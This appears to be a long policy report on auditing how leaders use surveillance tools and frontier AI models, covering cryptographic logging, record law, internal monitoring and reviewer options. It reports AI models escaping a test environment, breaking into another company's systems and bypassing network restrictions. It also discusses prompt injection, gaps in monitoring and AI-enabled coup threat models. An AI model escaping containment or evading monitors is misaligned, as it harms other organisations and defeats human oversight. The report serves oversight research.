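In 2013 the Obama administration told a judge that disclosing a FISA Court opinion could cause "exceptionally grave and serious damage", according to *Surveillance Court’s Opinions Must Remain Secret, Feds Say* (Kravets, 2013). The Electronic Frontier Foundation had sued for the opinion. The Justice Department argued that the FISA Court should decide whether to release it, although that court had told another group in 2007 to take such requests to the department, according to Mother Jones' *Justice Department Fights Release of Secret Court Opinion Finding Unconstitutional Surveillance* (2013). The government published a redacted version that August. Snowden's leaks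 had revealed much of the programme by then, so the release does not prove that the warning was false when officials made it. But it does show that, once they chose to, officials could separate the legal findings from the operational secrets.

### The Paragon logs in Italy

In January 2025, WhatsApp warned about 90 users that someone had targeted them with Graphite, spyware that the Israeli-founded company Paragon sells to governments. The users included Francesco Cancellato, who edits the Italian news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini and Beppe Caccia, from a group that rescues migrants at sea. Italy's domestic and foreign intelligence agencies were Paragon customers.

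Graphite keeps its database and audit log on the customer's premises. Members of COPASIR, the Italian parliament's intelligence committee, checked these records at the agencies. They reported in June 2025 that the agencies had used Graphite against Casarini and Caccia with official authorisation, which the committee considered lawful. They found no trace of Cancellato's number.

A log kept on government premises suits this kind of question, because the reviewers were looking for a particular number and no copy had to leave the building. But the answer rules out only those two agencies, and only if their logs were complete. A week later Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published forensic evidence that Graphite had infected the phone of another Fanpage journalist, Ciro Pellegrino. A foreign customer of Paragon could have been responsible, and the Italian logs would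 not show that.

COPASIR said that the Italian agencies and Paragon had first suspended the contracts and then ended them by mutual agreement. But Paragon told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that it had ended them itself, after Italy declined its offer of a way to check whether anyone had used the system against Cancellato. Italian intelligence officials replied that the check would have exposed secret activities to a private foreign company and harmed Italy's standing with its partners.

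Both sides had reasons to prefer their own version. Paragon markets itself as a vendor that drops customers who spy on journalists, and the government did not want to look as if a vendor had dropped it. Each also had a fair point about the audit. Paragon knew its software better than a parliamentary committee could, but a foreign company should not see a list of Italy's targets. If the agencies had given a court a fingerprint of the log every day, the committee could at least have checked that nobody had altered the log since, without showing it to Paragon.

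### How to commit to a secret record

A plain hash is the obvious fingerprint for a query, but it doesn't keep a short query secret. Suppose an agency publishes the hash of each phone number it searches for. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit American numbers, and a good graphics card can calculate roughly 10 billion hashes a second. Anyone with such a card could hash every possible number in about a second and find the match.

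Adding the time of the search does not help much. If the guesser knows the day, there are 86,400 seconds to try with each number, so one card would take about a day. A foreign intelligence agency with 1,000 cards would need less than a minute and a half.

A commitment solves this by mixing in a long random number. For each log entry, m, the agency chooses a fresh 256-bit number, r, and publishes

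C = H(r ‖ m)

The agency keeps r and m secret. Anyone trying to guess the phone number would also have to guess r, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, too many for any computer to try. Years later the agency can give r and m to a judge, who recalculates the hash and compares it with C. If someone has changed a search for a senator into a search for a spy, the hash will not match C, and nobody can feasibly find another r that makes it match.

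Merkle trees need the same precaution, because an inclusion proof may contain the fingerprint of a neighbouring entry, which could reveal that entry's contents if it is a plain hash. The number of commitments can also reveal sensitive information, since a jump from 1,000 to 5,000 in one night would suggest a crisis. The agency can hide this number by publishing only the root of the tree, once a day at a fixed time.

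An agency can still refuse to open a commitment or claim that it has lost r, but a judge would then know that a record existed and that the agency had failed to produce it.

### Proving totals without showing the searches

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Jonathan Frankle and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for a related problem: auditing the sealed orders that let American police obtain people's data from technology companies. Judges, police and companies each publish cryptographic commitments to their part of a case. They use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A company could prove, for example, that it handed over only what the judge's order allowed, without revealing the suspect's name or the order's contents to the public.

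The system can also add up numbers that nobody is willing to disclose. Suppose three offices made 12, 5 and 9 sensitive searches. Each office splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it, counting only the last two digits of the sum, and sends one share to each of three independent servers.

| Office | True number | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 41 | 88 | 83 |
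| B | 5 | 70 | 9 | 26 |
| C | 9 | 33 | 52 | 24 |
| Total, ignoring hundreds | 26 | 44 | 49 | 33 |

The servers publish 44, 49 and 33, which add up to 126. Dropping the hundred gives the correct total, 26, without revealing any office's number to any server. The servers need to be independent because all three could recover every office's number by pooling their shares. Frankle and colleagues proposed that the federal appeals courts run them, and found the calculation fast enough for the whole federal judiciary.

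When police demand data from a company, the judge, the police and the company each have a record, so a false record will conflict with the others. Searches inside an intelligence agency lack this check, because an analyst who searches messages the agency already holds deals with nobody outside it. The agency can prove that its total agrees with its own log, but there may be no second log to compare it with. An outside gateway that records each search independently would restore part of the check.

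### Logs that open only with several keys

Restoring a deleted log requires a full copy held outside the agency. Threshold encryption makes storing that copy less risky, because a court or data centre can hold it while several people must work together to decrypt it.

A straight line can illustrate the underlying idea, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret key is 7 and any two of three keyholders should be able to recover it. The system picks a random slope, say 3, and calculates 7 + 3x for x = 1, 2 and 3. It keeps only the remainders after division by 11, so the keyholders receive 10, 2 and 5.

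Together, the first two keyholders can work out that the value changes by 2 − 10 = −8 from one to the next, which is the same as 3 when only remainders after division by 11 count. Subtracting 3 from 10 gives the key, 7. The first keyholder alone knows only that the line passes through 10, and such a line could start at any number from 0 to 10, so the key could be any of them. Real systems use enormous numbers, and they use curves instead of lines when more than two people must agree. Keyholders can also decrypt a single entry together without assembling the full key, so they can investigate one search without exposing the rest.

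The keyholders might be the agency, a court, an inspector general and the two parties' leaders on a congressional committee, with any three of the five able to open an entry. If opening an entry takes t of n keyholders, anyone who controls t of them can read the log alone, and anyone who controls more than n − t can stop others from reading it. With three of five, a president must therefore control no more than two. The president arguably controls the agency and any inspector general the president can dismiss, which would already make two.

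### Whether the search was justified

None of these tools can determine whether a query was made for a good reason. An agency could publish a valid proof that a lawyer had approved every U.S. person query in its log, but the proof would not cover an American whom an analyst had labelled as a foreigner or picked out with an unlogged filter. The Italian logs contained Casarini and Caccia's names and a matching authorisation, but judges, parliament and voters still have to decide whether the state should put spyware on the phones of people who rescue migrants.

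Reviewers can at least use a total to decide where to look. American prosecutors must give defendants any evidence that might help clear them, and the FBI sometimes searches Section 702 data to find it. It made 17 such searches for Americans in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 1,083 in 2025, according to The American Prospect. Goitein suspects that agents are using this category to hide other searches, but the FBI may have become more careful about defendants' rights. A reviewer with security clearance could find out by checking whether each search was for a real prosecution and whether the defence received any useful evidence from it.

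## What record remains when leaders use frontier AI models?

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on and what "antimatter" meant, according to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*. New Scientist obtained his prompts under freedom of information law. Its first request, for his whole ChatGPT history, was refused (the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *FOI2025-00038*, 2025). That history would have included personal conversations, as the Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025) explains. A narrower request, for prompts Kyle had written as secretary of state, succeeded in March 2025 (the department's *FOI2025-00120*, 2025).

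The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* reports that journalists' earlier attempts to get ministers' search histories failed on the ground that a search produces no new information. A chatbot does write new text, so New Scientist had grounds to request Kyle's prompts. But his department decided which prompts counted as official, and readers could not compare the release with the copy on OpenAI's servers.

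Thousands of British civil servants were meanwhile using Redbox, a chatbot the government had built. Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025) reports that departments told New Scientist they kept no record of what people typed into it, so Redbox left a poorer record than a minister's consumer app had.

### How a prompt differs from a database search

A database search can return only what the database holds, but a model can also produce a plan. A minister who wanted to ruin a rival could ask a model for a strategy to frighten off her donors, and the model could write one from public information. An alert on searches for the rival's name in government databases would not go off, because nobody would have searched for her there.

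One prompt can also start a large number of searches by AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as databases, browsers and email. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in the mathematics of fluids, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If a leader used as many to investigate a political opponent and each ran 100 searches, the log would gain a million entries. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each entry would need about 2,800 hours. Reading the one instruction that started the searches would be far quicker, provided the log links each one to it.

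Prompts are easier to audit than police database searches in one respect, because they often contain the reason that the databases fail to collect. A police officer can type "investigation" and still see where a car has been, but a model usually can't help unless the user explains what they want, which gives the user a practical motive to be accurate.

A careful user can avoid scrutiny by splitting a task into smaller requests. An aide might ask for a list of a ministry's senior staff on Monday, their published political donations on Wednesday and a reorganisation plan on Friday, and each request could look routine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that uses an agent's original task to limit what it accumulates over several steps. Checks on individual actions miss the pattern, so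 only a later audit can find it. That audit needs the user's whole history, or the histories of all the aides involved if several share the work.

### What an AI usage log must contain

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Person who wanted the answer, and person who typed | The aide's name hides the leader's |
| Approver | Nobody can tell who allowed an exception |
| Model and exact version | A reviewer can't tell what it could do or would normally refuse |
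| Safeguards switched off | A request that needed special access looks ordinary |
| Prompt and earlier conversation | "Now do the same for her" means nothing alone |
| Files supplied | The sensitive material may be in an attachment |
| Tool actions | The chat may not show what the agents searched, sent or deleted |
| Output | Running the prompt again may produce a different answer |

The safeguards field matters most for people inside an AI company. Developers train most public models to refuse harmful requests, but they may also keep a helpful-only model, a version without that training, for research and testing. A chief executive who gets a plan from a helpful-only model may have avoided a refusal that any customer would have received. The log should also record any refusals, for the same reason that the FBI should keep the requests its deputy director turned down.

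Surapani and colleagues would also record where each instruction came from. An agent that reads a minister's email may find a hidden instruction to look up a journalist, and may follow it. This is called prompt injection. Without a record of the text that prompted the search, a reviewer might wrongly blame the minister, or the minister might falsely blame prompt injection for a search he ordered himself.

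A cryptographic signature can help to identify the person responsible for a search. In one scheme that Surapani and colleagues describe, the log records a person's authorisation at the start, and each agent that passes the task on adds a signed entry, so an auditor can trace a search back to the person who began the task. But if a minister approves "prepare me for tomorrow's debate" and an agent opens an opponent's tax records, the signature proves only that somebody used the minister's key, not that the minister meant the agent to open those records. Surapani and colleagues think more cryptography won't solve this, and suggest asking a human again before any action with serious consequences.

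Few organisations seem to have such a chain. Surapani and colleagues quote a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the software company Strata in which only 28% could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. Strata sells identity software, so it benefits from a low figure, and tracing actions in every system is a demanding standard. But that standard matters here, because a leader could hide what their agents did by using a single system that lacks this tracing.

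A complete log would be intrusive. It might hold a minister's half-formed ideas, legal advice and worries about a colleague's health, along with every document the agents read. Leaders who expect others to read it may ask fewer honest questions, or move to a tool that keeps no log. An organisation could reduce that risk by recording everything but opening an entry only when several keyholders agree. Surapani and colleagues mention a cheaper compromise, keeping full detail for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. This suits leaders less well, because a request for a political plan may involve no high-risk action.

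### Who holds the record

| Where the leader uses the model | Who can hold the record | How it can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | User and provider | The user deletes the chat or uses a private account |
| Business account with no data retention | Customer | The customer doesn't keep its own log |
| Government cloud | Department or its contractor | Nobody switches logging on |
| Classified network | Agency that runs the network | The agency keeps too little, or refuses to show it |
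| Developer's internal models | Developer | Executives control the staff who keep it |
| Copied weights on private computers | Whoever runs the computers | The operator never creates one |

When someone uses a consumer app, an investigator can seek records from both the user and the provider. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, but in May 2025 an American judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered the company to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied until September and did not cover business customers with "zero data retention" agreements, under which OpenAI does not store prompts after answering them. Companies have good reasons to want these agreements, such as protecting clients' secrets. But if the chief executive of such a company has told staff not to log prompts, a court may find no record at either the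 company or OpenAI.

A government cloud can keep every prompt under the department's own control, but only if someone sets it up that way. Amazon's Bedrock, which gives customers access to several companies' models, doesn't log prompts until the customer turns logging on. Redbox shows that a government can easily end up without records even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

The last row of the table is the hardest case. A model's weights are the numbers that make it work, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's servers. If a company head ordered staff to make a copy, the developer's security logs might record the transfer, but they would not record any later prompts. Developers publish open-weight models for anyone to download, so downloading one would not look suspicious. These models trail the best closed models by some months,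 so a leader who chose one for secrecy would give up some capability, but not much.

### Uploads by the head of the US cybersecurity agency

In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only". The uploads set off automated security warnings. Most staff at CISA's parent department could not open ChatGPT at work, but Gottumukkala had obtained an exception. The agency said he had permission and that his use was short and limited.

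The warnings came from software that detects sensitive files leaving government networks. It flagged the head of the agency as it would have flagged a clerk, which is encouraging because a leader can usually persuade a person to make an exception more easily than he can evade software. But if Gottumukkala had asked an approved internal chatbot to find compromising facts about a critic, the software would have flagged nothing, because no file would have left the network. The public learned of the uploads from the press at least five months after they happened, so the software did not by itself produce any outside review.

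### What OpenAI monitors inside the company

OpenAI has described its internal monitoring in unusual detail. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, followed a July incident in which the company's models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal use of frontier models that have access to tools. Staff who use a model for their ordinary work may give it access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so the monitors look especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

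OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring. Probes first check the model's internal activity, then a second model reviews what the first has done, an investigative agent looks further, and people respond to serious cases. In one incident on 20 September, an agent in training bypassed its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work.

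These monitors check the model's behaviour. An earlier version, which OpenAI described in March, looked for agents whose behaviour seemed inconsistent with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). If the chief executive asked for something improper and the agent did it, the agent would pass the first test. It might fail the second, but only if the company had a rule against what the executive wanted.

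Other safeguards cover some human misuse. Before staff can use a new model for ordinary work, OpenAI adds the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. These would presumably apply to an executive's prompts, but a plan to discredit a regulator involves neither danger. The company's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, covers risks including cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest of these to political misuse, but OpenAI groups the risks by type rather than by who instructs the model.

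None of the measures in these accounts deals specifically with executives. OpenAI does not say in them how long it keeps an executive's prompts, whether executives can use helpful-only models without someone else's approval, or who receives an alert about the chief executive. System cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, don't supply this information because they mainly give test results. These omissions are not evidence that OpenAI's leaders have misused anything. The documents focus on a different and urgent risk, that the models themselves will misbehave, and the company had just had a serious example.

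OpenAI nevertheless has many of the tools for a query audit. It can reconstruct an agent's actions to the minute, and it tests its monitors on recorded incidents and audits current internal traffic. In July it began monitoring whole sequences of actions by a long-running model, after finding failures that its earlier tests had missed (OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)). The same records could show what a person had asked agents to do over several weeks. OpenAI would have to decide to look for that, and to send the results to someone its executives don't control. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the outside assessors now working at the company are assigned to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems.

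### What vendors can see of military use

When a government runs a company's model on a classified network, the company may know very little about how officials use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told a court in March 2026 that it could not see what military users typed. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, added that the company could not switch the model off or change it during an operation, WIRED reported.

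OpenAI negotiated a closer view of how the Pentagon uses its models. In February 2026 it announced that, under their agreement, the models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety software and some of its security-cleared staff involved. The company said this would let it verify for itself that the Pentagon was keeping to agreed limits, such as a ban on mass surveillance of Americans. The agreement otherwise allows "all lawful purposes". If a defence secretary asked a model for an uncooperative senator's weak points, the request might not break any limit that the software was built to detect.

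The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

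A developer could influence a model's behaviour through training before delivery without ever seeing a prompt. Reading prompts would not give an auditor that influence, so the ruling provides no strong reason for the government to reject a read-only log held by a cleared reviewer. The ruling does make vendors less promising as reviewers. A government that fears a company's hidden influence is unlikely to want to show it the defence secretary's questions, and a company that has seen a competitor lose business over the conditions it set has a reason not to ask for access.

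### What American law requires

The Federal Records Act covers information that an agency records in the course of public business and that is worth keeping as evidence of its decisions and activities. A long exchange in which an official works out a new policy with a chatbot could easily qualify, but a question about the meaning of "antimatter" could probably be deleted within a week. The official or the agency initially decides what qualifies, so the law doesn't guarantee a full log.

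Congress tightened the rules on private accounts in 2014, but it had email in mind. An official who uses a private account for government business must copy an official account when sending the message or forward it there within 20 days. The rule defines electronic messages as those between individuals, which excludes exchanges with a chatbot. The broader duty to keep records still applies, but an official who works on policy through a personal ChatGPT account doesn't face the same clear deadline.

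Enforcement depends on three officials, all of whom the president can dismiss. An agency head who learns that someone has unlawfully destroyed records must tell the Archivist of the United States, who can ask the attorney general to recover them. Trump dismissed the Archivist in February 2025.

The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes the official records of presidents and their close staff public property. Presidents manage those records while in office, and the public generally can't request them until five years after the president leaves. In April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Act was unconstitutional. Even if the courts reject that opinion, a prompt survives only if the president's own staff save it, and outsiders generally couldn't request it until years after any damage was done.

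Neither Act applies to the head of an AI company. A company must preserve evidence once it expects a lawsuit, and some industries, such as stockbroking, have stricter rules. California requires large AI developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but that rule does not require them to record what the chief executive asked.

### The EU AI Act and its national security exclusion

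The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, also requires organisations that use such systems to keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A ministry may therefore have no logs to keep if its supplier holds them. Six months is also a short time for catching misuse by leaders, since the Braselton police chief's searches went on for more than a year.

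Neither duty applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the rules for law enforcement, employment and other uses listed in the Act's Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards are late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to an updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

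Even then, the Act won't cover most of what a leader does with a chatbot. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, so a general assistant that drafts a minister's speeches normally isn't high-risk, unlike a tool for ranking job applicants. Surapani and colleagues note that a system in a listed field can still be exempt if it only does preparatory work or a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through the requirements with a bank and found that an organisation building a high-risk tool on another company's closed model may also struggle to get the technical information it needs to show compliance.

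Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. The log must show when someone used the system, which database it checked, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. It does not have to name the person who ordered the search. If a minister asked an official to identify the people at a demonstration, the log could meet the minimum by naming the officials who checked the matches, without naming the minister.

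The Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. If a police force also uses an intelligence agency's model in ordinary criminal cases, the model's use is no longer exclusive, and the police use falls under the Act. But the government whose leader used the model will often be the first to decide whether that use counts as national security.

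## Who could review leaders' use of frontier AI models?

A police chief can look up a former girlfriend in a database without help, but a leader who wants to sabotage an election has always needed analysts, lawyers, programmers and sometimes soldiers, any of whom may refuse, resign or call a reporter. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could do these people's work and so remove this check. This is a reason to audit leaders' use of AI even when nobody suspects them of wrongdoing.

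Suppose each person involved in a plan has a 10% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plan that needs 20 people has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of staying secret. If AI agents do most of the work and the leader needs only two people, that chance rises to 81%. Real leaders pick loyal helpers, so large plans probably stay secret more often than this, but replacing helpers with software still makes exposure less likely.

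Forethought describes three dangers. AI systems that replace soldiers or officials might obey one person, a developer might secretly build a model that is loyal to one person, and a few people might have exclusive access to a model far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. A query audit is most useful against the third danger. Chief executives could demand to use such a model unmonitored because monitoring slows them down or creates legal risk, and heads of state could cite national security.

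Exclusive access can also begin for a good reason. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too capable at hacking for general release and limited it to its own staff and selected organisations. The restriction was probably sensible, but for two months people at one company decided who could use the model and who could prepare defences against it. In June the company released a model of the same class to the public with extra safeguards.

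### What *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends

The paper recommends that AI companies log internal use of models and review patterns of activity alongside each user's role and duties, because some misuse becomes apparent only over many sessions.

For helpful-only models, Forethought suggests logging and monitoring every use, or requiring several people's permission. It would be safest for companies not to train such models at all, but researchers have legitimate reasons to work without safeguards, such as measuring how dangerous a model could be. Technical staff can also remove safeguards from an ordinary model by training it further, as they often do in research, so a rule that covered only models labelled "helpful-only" would miss these models.

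The paper favours sharing access to a model over monitoring its use. If a model is exceptionally good at political strategy, developers should release that ability to the public where possible. Otherwise, the board, employees, auditors, regulators and politicians from several parties should get the same access as the chief executive or head of state. An opposition party with the same model could at least anticipate the advice its opponents were getting. Where even this is too risky, several trusted people or organisations should receive the logs and transcripts.

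Sharing a dangerous capability makes it easier for terrorists or foreign spies to obtain, so Forethought would vary access by capability. It would share strategic advice widely and give hacking tools first to people securing important systems. It would not share military capabilities widely, but would have several government bodies oversee them.

A leader powerful enough to stage a coup might also be powerful enough to switch off the safeguards. The paper accepts this, but replies that some safeguards, such as terms in a contract between a company and a government, need another party's consent to remove. It also expects many leaders to be opportunists, who would seize power only if an easy chance came up. Logging makes seizing power harder, so this is a plausible defence of it, though the paper does not measure how many would-be plotters are opportunists. Finally, the paper argues that leaders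 themselves should want protection, because they do not know who will hold power next. That argument is most persuasive well before an election, while each party can still imagine losing.

The case made in "AI-Enabled Coups" rests on a forecast, since the paper said in April 2025 that models would have to be far more capable than those of the time to pose the danger it described. But abuses short of a coup also justify auditing leaders. Lyndon Johnson abused his power when he asked the FBI to run checks on journalists, and today's models could already help with abuse on that scale.

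### Seven reviewers and five tests

Anyone who reviews a leader's use of frontier AI models must be independent of that leader, able to see and understand the log of that use, cleared to read any secrets in it, and able to stop improper use.

| Reviewer | Independent? | Sees the log? | Competent? | Cleared? | Can stop the use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company security team | No | Yes | Yes | Some staff | Yes, until overruled |
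| Company board | Partly | If it asks | With advisers | Usually few directors | Yes |
| Evaluators inside the company | Partly | What the company allows | Yes | Possibly some | No |
| Inspector general | Partly | Own agency's records | With technical staff | Yes | No |
| Legislature | Mostly | Has to demand it | With technical staff | Members and some staff | Slowly, through laws and budgets |
| Court | Yes | What parties submit | With experts | Judges | Yes, by order |
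| AI reviewer with fixed rules | If the leader cannot alter it | Every entry | Unevenly | Can run on a secret network | Yes, if access depends on it |

The security team is best placed to notice misuse, since it can spot an unlogged model or a strange request within minutes. It is also the least independent reviewer, because the chief executive can usually dismiss its head. It should therefore also send its alerts about the chief executive to someone else.

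A company's board can dismiss the chief executive. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, directors can also inspect company records for purposes related to their duties, and those records would presumably include a log of prompts. But using these powers against a popular leader is hard. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

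Inspectors general have uncertain job security, and their authority has gaps. They can examine their agency's use of a model and its dealings with contractors, but none supervises an AI company as a whole. The White House is the office best placed to misuse a model for a president, but it is among the least covered because it has no inspector general of its own.

American law on covert action offers a model for reporting to a legislature. A president must approve each operation in writing and inform Congress's intelligence committees, or in exceptional cases only eight congressional leaders. The law also forbids covert action intended to influence American politics. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has proposed similar rules for the riskiest national security uses of AI. Her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) explains that these uses are hard to oversee in the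 ordinary way because secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing inside the agencies, and even the agencies can't fully see how their models reach an answer.

Requiring a leader to notify legislators works only if the leader does so. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran in writing and directed the CIA not to tell Congress. Members found out that November, after a Lebanese magazine published the story. If the system that ran the model notified Congress automatically, a president would have to interfere with the system to keep Congress from finding out.

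Courts are the most independent reviewers in the table, but they can act only when somebody brings a case. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was going to intercept their messages. A senator would have similar difficulty showing that a minister had used a chatbot to research the senator's weaknesses. Congress could avoid this problem by requiring a judge to approve certain uses in advance, as it does for wiretaps.

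An AI reviewer could read every prompt at once, and a leader couldn't pressure it by cutting its salary, though it would still make many mistakes. A Forethought paper suggests that models should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. But the company might also have built the reviewer, and the same paper warns that an auditing model could have a secret loyalty. Using another developer's model would reduce this risk. If that model were open-weight, the company could run it on its own machines without sending prompts to a competitor. Outsiders could keep a fingerprint of the reviewer's weights and rules to detect a replacement.

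None of the seven options passes every test, so reviewing leaders' use requires a combination. In a company, software could check every entry, evaluators could check that the software covers every model, and the board could act on the findings. In a government, whoever reads the entries should answer to the legislature, and a court should have the power to stop a use, because a president can too easily influence officials who answer to him.

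### Evaluators with an employee's access

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to let a team of outside evaluators work inside it. Anthropic began doing this within weeks. By October, six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had desks and equipment at Anthropic and could use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

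According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators can watch models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and talk to staff directly. Talking to staff may matter most for an audit of leaders, because an engineer asked by the chief executive to remove a model's safeguards could tell an evaluator without going through a manager.

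Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outsiders need to check whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. Apollo is seeking this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the check is a good one. An evaluator could compare a list of every running copy of a model with a list of the monitored ones. A chief executive's private copy would appear only on the first list, so the evaluator could find it without reading any prompts.

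The independence of such evaluators is disputed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold shares in the company they assess. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm that will supply another team, and that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation, which gives Accenture a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

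Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives. The article also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. However, American bank regulators can order a bank to stop a practice and remove its executives, while METR's main power is to publish what it finds.

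A published report can still leave out important evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a reasonable concern for a report about research methods. The same right would seriously weaken an audit of executives, because everything a chief executive types into an internal model is non-public. METR did keep the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. If a future report disclosed that a company had redacted a section on its executives' use of models, directors and journalists would at least know what to ask about.

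### Do current proposals cover the chief executive?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to have internal controls on their frontier models, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

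The board committee is the part of the accord most useful for auditing leaders, because it lets evaluators report to someone other than the chief executive. But the controls it oversees cover what models can do and whether they misbehave, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The accord does not mention executives' own use of the models.

In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law based on five principles:

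- companies would have to assess their models' risks
- outsiders would test and audit the models
- evaluators would work inside the companies
- limits on speed would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- the government would help set the pace of frontier development

These principles concern how companies build and test models, and none is specifically about who uses them. Embedded evaluators might come across an executive's prompts, but in September Amodei described their job as verifying safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess whether models are aligned. Under that description, if a company publicly committed to logging and reviewing its executives' use of helpful-only models, checking the log would become part of the evaluators' job without a new law.

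The prospects for a law improved in November's elections. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for AI legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. The accusation has some force against a duty to host teams of evaluators, given what Anthropic and Accenture expect to spend. It is much weaker against a duty to log a chief executive's prompts, because logging would cost a small company almost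 nothing and would constrain the people accused of writing the rules.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the companies for a different reason. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. His objection is a reason to give someone outside the companies the power to stop an executive, but it doesn't justify keeping evaluators out in the meantime, as long as nobody mistakes them for regulators.

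### Would leaders stop asking honest questions?

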